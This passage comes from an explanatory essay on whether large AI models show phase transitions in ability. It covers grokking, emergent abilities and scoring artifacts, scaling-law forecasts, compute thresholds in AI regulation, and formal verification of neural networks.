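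A rough calculation shows why a threshold exists. A random clause rules out one in eight of all the possible assignments of values. With n variables and αn clauses, the expected number of solutions is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn),

which drops below 1 once α passes about 5.19. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull up the average. The figure of 4.27 comes from experiments and from methods that physicists developed for disordered magnets. Rigorous proofs so far put the threshold only between about 3.5 and 4.5.

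Random satisfiability is the clearest case in which a modest change in one quantity can make a quick check impractically slow, but that quantity is the ratio of clauses to variables, not the number of variables. A random formula with a million variables and two clauses for each is easy, while one with several hundred variables near the threshold can take a solver hours. Adding more clauses beyond the threshold makes the problem easier again. If the solver finishes, its answer is as trustworthy at the threshold as elsewhere. Formulas from real programs aren't random, which is why solvers can often handle millions of variables.

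### Networks that change suddenly during training

Most of the sudden changes researchers have found in neural networks happen during training, while the network's size stays fixed. Steinhardt cited the best understood of these, grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples jumps after a long delay.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, including Steinhardt, traced grokking inside the small modular-addition network, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and then analysed its internal workings.

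The network adds numbers by turning around a circle. The numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around it, like the hours on a clock face, so adding a number means turning by some angle. For example, 40 + 90 = 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17. The network turns each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, combines them using the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches. On one circle, 17 and 18 are only about 3 degrees apart and would score almost the same. The network therefore uses several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

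Nanda and colleagues then measured how far this method had developed in saved copies of the network. They measured the error when they kept only the circular components of the network's output, and the error on training examples when they removed those components. In their main run, the network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the circular method, although it still did badly on new pairs. It then lost the memorised answers over a few thousand more passes, and its performance on new pairs rose sharply. A penalty on large parameters drove this last step, because the circular method needs smaller parameters overall than memorising every pair.

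So the visible score does jump, but only after a gradual internal change. The control parameter, if we use that term, is training time. A theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, summarised in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), does treat grokking in simplified two-layer networks as a first-order transition. In that theory, memorising and generalising are competing states, and generalising eventually becomes the more stable.

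A similar change happens in language models during training. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor", an induction head helps the model to follow the next "Ms" with "Okafor". These heads formed within a short stretch of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text, and a small bump appeared in their otherwise smooth error curves.

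Training time was again the quantity that varied. Depth also mattered, because one-layer models never formed induction heads, which need one head to pass information to another in a later layer. But two layers were enough, so if this is a threshold in size, every language model in ordinary use is far beyond it.

Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a model of only 3.6 million parameters, trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Between training passes 230 and 250, several measures changed at the same time. The average length of correctly spelled words started to rise steeply from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and the fragments "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The usual error curve showed nothing unusual. All five runs, from different random starting points, showed the same pattern.

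Hong and Hong present the agreement between several independent measures as the best evidence for a transition, but one of those measures is weaker evidence than it seems. They cut the model's text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. Early in training this ratio is near 1 for correct words and well below 1 for incorrect ones, and by the end the two have swapped. Hong and Hong interpret the swap as a move from random to regular usage. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the mean count is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. The swap would therefore follow from any rise in the share of correct words, whether sudden or slow.

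The timing does look abrupt. However, a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, and this kind of all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested one model size and one dataset, and that they have yet to repeat the measurement at several sizes, as a physicist would to tell a true transition from a steep curve. Their study does support the claim that abrupt-looking changes don't require a large model.

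### Double descent and the size of the model

Double descent is a better candidate for a transition in model size. As a network gets larger, its error on new examples falls, rises to a peak, then falls again.

For example, a curve with three adjustable numbers, fitted to ten slightly inaccurate measurements, misses some of the points but follows the trend. With ten adjustable numbers, exactly one curve passes through every point, and it usually swings wildly between points. With a thousand, infinitely many curves pass through every point, and common fitting methods pick a fairly smooth one. Error on new data peaks where the model has just enough freedom to fit its training data perfectly.

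Krakauer and colleagues reject double descent as evidence of emergence because ordinary linear and polynomial regression shows it too. Later work supports them. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds that even a linear model can have an extra peak if its training examples come from two different groups. One peak stays where the number of adjustable features equals the total number of examples, and the other comes where it equals the number of examples in one of the groups. With 500 examples, 200 of them from that group, the peaks would be at 500 and 200 features, and a statistician could calculate both positions before fitting the model.

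Krakauer and colleagues are more persuaded by a result that Guth and Ménard were still writing up at the time. Guth and Ménard looked inside image-recognition networks and measured how strongly the learned weights favour some directions over others. Before the peak, strength falls exponentially from the strongest direction to the weakest, so a limited number of directions account for nearly all of it. At the peak, the pattern becomes scale-free, with a long tail and no natural cut-off. For example, if strength halves every ten directions, the hundredth direction has about a thousandth of the first one's strength, but if strength is inversely proportional to rank, it has a hundredth.

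This is close to what a physicist would want, since a measurable internal quantity changes form at the same point as the behaviour. But it doesn't establish a critical size for AI models, because the peak moves when the amount of training data changes, and the result concerns image networks, not language models. Other measurements suggest that networks' properties stabilise as they grow. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) found that about 30 directions carried the useful information in a layer 128 units wide, and that the scale of this learned part rose with width towards a finite limit.

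### What the analogy lacks

Some recent work on language does define an order parameter. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) studies a large family of grammars with random rules. Their output changes from gibberish to structured text as a temperature-like parameter varies. Earlier studies took an order parameter from the physics of disordered magnets, but left open whether this change was a true phase transition. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a true phase transition in a related model, even when each symbol interacts only with nearby symbols.

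These grammars are not trained on text, however, and the change does not come from making them larger. They show that a system for producing language can have phases, but they do not show that ChatGPT does.

A magnet is easy to summarise because every atom follows the same rule, and averaging over the atoms gives the magnetisation. Training gives each parameter of a network its own value and role, so we can learn almost nothing about what the network can do from the average of those values. Krakauer and colleagues add that temperature is a single number, while "scale" on a graph of model performance means a vast amount of text, a vast number of interacting parameters, or both.

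Researchers have no agreed order parameter, so they choose different observables, such as a score, an error curve or the spelling of words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a claim of emergence should name both the observable and the series of models it covers. The models can differ in size, training time, data diversity or several other ways, but each choice makes a different claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "phase transition" more loosely, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representation, and says that the two need not happen together or be equally abrupt. This account fits grokking, but it also covers changes that a physicist would call gradual.

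Another obstacle is that developers train models at only a few sizes, as with GPT-3. Anyone with a computer can solve the random-graph equation at c = 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, but a developer would have to train about 73 models to cover the range from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters in steps of 10 per cent.

### What a phase transition would mean for checking

If large models did go through phase transitions, tests of a model before a transition would not be a reliable guide to the model after it. Someone could measure how liquid water flows at 50 different temperatures and still learn nothing about whether ice will bear a person's weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns that trends in small models offer limited insight for forecasting larger ones.

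Such a transition would not defeat every check. A tester who runs all 12,769 pairs through the modular-addition network gets a correct verdict both before and after it groks. The transition only makes the first verdict out of date. A behavioural test works in the new phase if someone reruns it there, and a developer who knew roughly where the transition was would know when to do so.

Physics also supports pessimism less than people who use the analogy tend to assume, because many transitions are highly predictable. A small piece of iron loses its magnetism at practically the same temperature as a large one, so researchers can measure that temperature on the small piece. Graphs of 1,000 points are enough to locate the critical value of c to within about a tenth. Both methods work because researchers can vary the temperature or the average number of links in a small sample. If the critical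 quantity is size itself, every small model is below the threshold, and researchers have to look for precursors of the transition in those models.

Continuous transitions often provide such precursors. Below the threshold in a random graph, the component containing a randomly chosen point has 1/(1 − c) members on average, which is 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. Someone who plotted these numbers could anticipate the giant component without knowing the equation for S.

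First-order transitions give less warning. Water's density barely changes between 95 °C and 99 °C, so measuring it would barely show that boiling is near. Very clean water can stay liquid above its boiling point until something disturbs it, and then it boils violently. If model transitions were like this, a model could be past its threshold and still pass every test designed for the old phase.

The neural-network evidence gives some hope of finding precursors. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared ten models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and found that they mastered a set of tasks in a similar order during training. The rank correlations between a 1-billion-parameter model and the other nine ran from 0.72 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. A small model can therefore help predict what a larger one will learn next, though not when. The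 similarity held only when a task counted as learned at a fixed score of 80 per cent.

Monitoring is harder for an ability that no model has yet shown, because nobody has a finished mechanism to work back from. The modular-addition network had clear precursors that changed steadily for thousands of passes, but Nanda and colleagues could measure them only because they had already analysed the finished network and knew which circles to look for. The same measures would help monitor another network trained on the same sums. Similarly, anyone who knows the pattern for induction heads can test for it by giving a model a random string of tokens twice.

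## Can a large model be predicted from smaller ones?

Developers plan expensive training runs around the loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss changes smoothly over an enormous range of model sizes. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a text.

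A scaling law is an equation that relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020. Most researchers now use a form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind made popular in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses. E is the loss that would remain even with infinite parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

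Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers have since disputed these values, but they are good enough for an example. The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability for the right token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 2.39 | 9% |
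| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 12% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold on the same data reduces the loss less than half as much as increasing both parameters and data tenfold. With 20 billion tokens, no number of parameters could bring the loss below about 2.23. The equation has no threshold, so if loss were all that mattered, there would be little reason to think that a large model is a different kind of system.

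### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

But people use models for particular tasks, and a model's performance on one task can change abruptly while its loss, which is an average over all tokens, falls smoothly. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. If the probability that a model gives to those answers rises from 0.1 to 0.99, its loss falls by ln(9.9)/1,000,000, or about 0.000002, which is too small to see on a graph. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) compares this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any single day.

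Ganguli and colleagues use three-digit addition as one example. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of these sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. A plot of only the small versions would have shown a flat line near zero. The researchers worried that harmful abilities could arrive in the same way.

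In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They acknowledge that loss follows smooth curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. But they list dozens of abilities for which performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. They call this a phase transition.

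One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, so even GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from the smaller model.

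The thresholds can vary with the training data, however. DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to score clearly above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. DeepMind's Chinchilla needed only 70 billion, with about the same training compute, because it was trained on more data per parameter. Wei and colleagues say that better data can give a smaller model the same ability, and that they are not claiming any particular scale is necessary.

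### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they counted in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give either full credit or none. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping.

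Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰, by the same arithmetic as Dijkstra's estimate for a program with many components.

| Accuracy per token | All 10 tokens right | All 100 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
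| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The first column rises steadily, but from the second column alone, the ability would seem to appear between the second row and the fourth. With 100-token answers, it would seem to appear even later. Tests with few questions make the jump look sharper. At 0.5 per token, about one answer in a thousand is perfect, so a model would score exactly zero on a 200-question test about four times out of five.

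Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models even though their scores hadn't changed. But they didn't think scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Their objection has some merit, but each multiple-choice question is also marked either right or wrong. If the probability of the right option rises from 24 to 26 per cent while the best wrong option stays at 25 per cent, the mark goes from 0 to 1.

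A practical objection to Schaeffer and colleagues is that some users need every digit to be right, such as a clerk who asks a model to copy a ten-digit account number or a nurse who asks it to calculate a dose. For them, a rise from 0.35 to 0.90 in the share of fully correct answers determines whether they can use the model, even though it results from a smooth improvement in per-digit accuracy.

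Because the underlying cause is smooth, a forecaster can extend the curve for single tokens and then calculate the score for whole answers. But this calculation magnifies errors. For a 100-token answer, a forecast of 0.97 accuracy per token implies a score of 5 per cent. If the true accuracy turns out to be 0.99, the score will be 37 per cent, so an error of 0.02 per token is enough to miss most of the jump.

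### The same recipe, run two hundred times

Both sides of this dispute mostly looked at one trained model per size. Training starts from random numbers and presents the data in a random order, so two models of the same size trained on the same data will differ. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such models differ.

Researchers trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add long numbers. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the networks could handle the longer sums. The share of networks in the successful cluster rose gradually with network size.

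A gradual rise of this sort can look abrupt. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size, 45 per cent at the next and 60 per cent at the one after, the chance of success rises by the same amount each time, but the most common result changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network per size could easily see no improvement and then a sudden jump. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some random starting points produced a sudden jump and others a steady climb.

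To test whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the two clusters, they replaced the score with the loss on the worst token in each answer. The clusters remained under this measure, which can't jump unless the model's probabilities do.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the researchers took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained each model further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

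When exam questions made up a tenth of the training data, the smaller model's runs fell into two groups. Some scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The larger model scored around 25 per cent or better on every run, but so did the smaller one once exam questions made up more than a fifth of its training data. The losses on exam answers also formed two clusters, while the losses on ordinary text formed only one.

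These results fit poorly with Schaeffer and colleagues' account because each run has either learned the method or it hasn't, so the clusters remain under a smooth measure. They also fit poorly with Wei and colleagues' account because the ability doesn't appear at any particular size, and by chance a small network can have it when a larger one doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt effect of size. In their addition experiments, runs first succeeded at three layers when they varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Below that minimum, retraining with new random numbers didn't help. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so a researcher who trained one network per size would have put it in the wrong place.

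If an ability appears in one training run out of ten at a given size, a developer who trains a single model will probably not see it. The developer would need 29 runs in a row without the ability to establish with 95 per cent confidence that it appears in fewer than one run in ten, and nobody trains a frontier model 29 times. A clean result for one model may not hold even for another model of the same size. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn English statements into questions. Most of those with six layers learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100 per cent on the hardest cases, but some learned a shortcut from the same data and scored 0.

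All of these models are tiny by current standards, and replacing two layers is not the same as training from scratch. Nobody outside the large companies knows how much frontier models would vary from run to run, and the companies may not know either, because a second run is so expensive.

### Why size favours rare tasks

Larger models do better on average, and luck can't explain this. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) traces the advantage to competition inside the network. The paper studies networks that learn a mixture of tasks, each of which depends on several features of the input. A feature's utility is how often the task occurs multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task. The paper proves that, in this simplified setting, the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

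Suppose a common task makes up 92 per cent of the data and a rare task makes up 8 per cent. In each task, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data, so the common task's utilities are 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058, and the rare task's begin at 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all three for the common task. It represents the rare task's first feature only when it has room for four.

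Meanwhile, the total error falls from 0.72 with one feature to 0.49 with two, 0.39 with three, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with five. A reader could not tell from these totals that the network started on a new task at the fourth step. In this example, the same cause produces both a smooth loss and a sudden ability, and the suddenness is not an artifact of the scoring method.

The three-feature network could have learned the rare task if that had been its only task. Huang and colleagues found that small networks learn a little about a rare task from each example, but training on common tasks then overwrites it. Larger networks have already learned the common tasks well enough that further training on them no longer causes large adjustments, so what they learn about the rare task lasts until the next example.

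They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, and added invented tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complicated tasks. This effect of parameter count supports the view that size can produce a new ability. But it is Adler's superficial difference of kind, and in the simplified setting anyone who knows the frequencies can calculate the size threshold. A developer can also move the threshold by adding examples of the task.

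### How good the forecasts are

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict performance from loss. Performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest, performance worsened as loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

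The same task could also fall into different categories in different studies. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean curve in another's, perhaps because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. On a reading test, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues conclude that current practice is unreliable and leave open whether better methods would make prediction reliable.

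Researchers at Apple were more successful. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the share of correct answers, Q, directly from training compute, C:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

For example, if the right-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in compute, a score of 20 per cent rises to 45 per cent and then to 67 per cent. The predictions for twelve well-known tests were wrong by an average of 2 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

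Krajewski and colleagues used one carefully controlled recipe and a short list of popular tests, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the 39 per cent figure. When fitting the curve, they also left out models that scored within five points of chance. This makes the fit more accurate, but the method can't be used until an ability has begun to show. For GPT-3's addition scores, there would have been no usable data below 6 billion parameters.

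Small models may also be better predictors than people think. In the October 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss equation to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked it on one with 268 million. Before training a model, a developer chooses settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

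Earlier researchers who thought that scaling laws broke down in small models had probably not tuned those models well enough. Trying hundreds of settings is practical with models this small, because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

Good settings were easier to find for larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, and at 134 million parameters, 28.1 per cent did. The smaller models were more sensitive to the choice of settings, which is the opposite of what someone would expect if systems became less orderly as they grew.

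But a law that holds for small models may not predict very large ones well. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate batches of runs, the curves agreed near the data and then drifted apart. The main cause was E, the loss that remains at any scale, which has little visible effect until the other two terms become small. Fits with E at 1.6 and 1.8 could match small models equally well. That difference of 0.2 is about the gap in loss between the models with 10 billion and 70 billion parameters in the earlier table.

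A correct forecast of a large model's loss is not enough to predict its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities when they have the same loss. A developer can use this to choose the better of two designs, but not to predict which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached yet. The relationship also fails when the training data changes.

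### Forecasting from models that score zero

Two methods from 2026 try to get useful information from models that fail a test completely. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the preceding steps.

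Patel and colleagues combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking by loss on general web text gave only 0.36. This weaker result fits the warning about training data, since the models came from different families. They also used their measures early in a training run to forecast accuracy after 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of other methods.

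Ranking existing models is easier than forecasting a larger one. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) attempt such a forecast by making the test easier in small steps. They show the model part of a correct solution, for instance the first third, or the whole solution with a random half of the words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. With enough help, small models that score zero on the original test score above zero.

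The researchers measure accuracy at many levels of help and many model sizes, then fit one S-shaped curve to all the results. In that curve, a given amount of help raises accuracy as much as a given amount of extra compute. To forecast a large model's score on the real test, they enter that model's compute and set the help to zero.

They fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, then forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The model scored 25.9 per cent. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of that, while an ordinary scaling law's was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the ordinary scaling law predicted a score close to 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

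These forecasts also depended on training more than one model at each size. In the GSM8K experiment, the average error was 10.2 points with one run per size and 3.3 with several, as one would expect from Zhao and colleagues' results.

At least some sudden rises were predictable from smaller models that showed no sign of them on the ordinary test. This counts against the common view, found in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), that such abilities are inherently unpredictable. The evidence is still thin, because only one of the model families was a true series that the developers had trained with the same recipe at many sizes.

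All of these methods need a test, so they can't forecast an ability that has no test. Those that use hints also need correct solutions. van Adrichem and colleagues can forecast whether a larger model will solve school mathematics problems because people have already written and solved the problems. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model's makers may not know about an ability until someone happens to supply the right input. For example, one company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game, and players soon found that they could get it to discuss anything.

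### A steady index and a leap on one test

Progress at the frontier looks smooth or sudden depending on the measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch puts the growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

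ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at its release in March 2026, with 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. At its usual rate, the index would have risen by about 7 points over those six months.

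An index of many tests is easier to predict than a single test, partly because of averaging. Scores on individual tests can jump while the index rises steadily, as long as the jumps come at different times. However, Epoch found that the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast from the earlier trend would have been too low.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 also exaggerates the leap. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the AI system needed, then squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many moves as a person therefore gets 1 per cent. If a system scored the same on every level, 0.50 per cent would mean about 14 times as many moves as a person, 30.16 per cent about 1.8 times and 62.7 per cent about 1.3 times. These figures are only rough, because real scores also include unfinished levels, which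 count as zero. But much of the improvement in playing clearly happened in the range where fewer moves barely raise the score.

Neither measure is much use for judging the effect of size, because the developers changed their training methods between releases and haven't published the models' parameter counts. The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A scaling law based on parameters and data could not have predicted this 37-point gain, because the model itself did not change.

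### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers have still had to choose thresholds for regulating large models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

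Compute is appealing because a developer can calculate it before training starts. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, a model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters on every token would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 4 trillion tokens. A law that counted parameters would treat that model the same as one such as Trinity-Large-Thinking, which also has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time, and so would need about 128 trillion tokens to reach the same compute.

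Nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁵ operations. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values and the best split between parameters and data, doubling the compute removes about a tenth of the loss that scale can remove. Two models just above and below the threshold would therefore be almost impossible to tell apart. The threshold only determines which models get a closer look.

A training-compute threshold is a rough way to pick out capable models, because compute is only one source of ability. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests when it was released about six months later, yet Epoch AI estimates that it probably took less training compute. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Better data can also lower the scale at which an ability appears, as Wei and colleagues noted, and extra compute used while a model is answering doesn't count towards the threshold.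 As developers find more ways to improve models without adding training compute, a fixed threshold will miss models that are more capable than those it was meant to catch.

The AI Act allows exceptions to its compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, for reasons that include how many businesses use the model. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. In either case, somebody has to produce evidence about what that particular model can do, which a compute figure can't provide.

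## Can a large model be checked from the inside?

A forecast from small models provides little information about the particular model a developer ends up with, but the developer has access to every parameter of that model. Access to a program's code made it possible to prove things about how the program behaves on inputs nobody had tested. Researchers have tried to do the same with neural networks for about ten years.

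### Proving something about a network

A proof about a network needs a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness step out of 255 in each pixel. The condition might be that the network labels all of these pictures "stop sign". Proving this doesn't show that the network recognises stop signs in general. The research company Galois points out in *Formal methods + AI* that it is hard to define in pixel values what makes a picture a stop sign and not a tree. Researchers therefore usually prove claims about inputs close to a known example.

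In most networks that people verify, a unit is "on" if its total is positive, in which case it passes that total on, and "off" otherwise, in which case it passes on zero. If we know which units are on, the network only multiplies inputs by constants and adds them up, and a standard method called linear programming can find the worst output in the region. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

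Calculating bounds takes less computation. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The final output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. A simple bounding method gives each unit a range of 0 to 1, and therefore gives the sum a range of 0 to 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays below 1.5, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once, which no value of x can cause.

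Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. When x is positive, the second unit is off, and when x is negative, the first unit is off. The sum is at most 1 in both cases.

In a deep network, each layer's loose bounds become the next layer's inputs, so the looseness compounds. If each layer doubled it, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000. The best verifiers therefore alternate between the two methods. They calculate bounds, split a unit into its on and off cases, and calculate again until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. Many units never need splitting because the bounds already show that they stay on or stay off throughout the region. If only 20 of the 300 units are undecided, there are about a million cases instead of 2³⁰⁰.

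Guy Katz and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to verify neural networks built for a realistic task in 2017. Their tool, Reluplex, extended linear programming to handle on-off units, and considered a unit's on and off cases separately only when it had to. They used it on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 units, five inputs such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and five pieces of advice to choose from. One property they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some properties took seconds to settle, others took days, and some runs never finished.

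### What verifiers can handle now

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on the same ACAS Xu networks and many others. The tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu tasks. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The table gives results on some of the benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

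| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Two-input lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
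| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Parameter count doesn't reliably predict which proofs are hard. The winning tool proved every property for only a few networks, and one of them was VGG-16, the largest. Only two tools could prove anything about the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. The number of inputs also matters. A network with two inputs is easier to check because a verifier can cut the input region into small squares.

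How much a proof covers also depends on the property being checked. The VGG-16 properties concern small changes to the pixels of chosen images. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but they are all nearly identical images.

One benchmark comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its outputs. It turns units that bounds could have settled into units that need splitting. The extra difficulty therefore comes entirely from how the network is built.

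Another benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks with a single hidden layer, so verifying the network means solving the formula. No known method is fast on every 3-SAT formula, so no known verifier is fast on every network. Like Turing's theorem about programs, this limit applies even to small examples.

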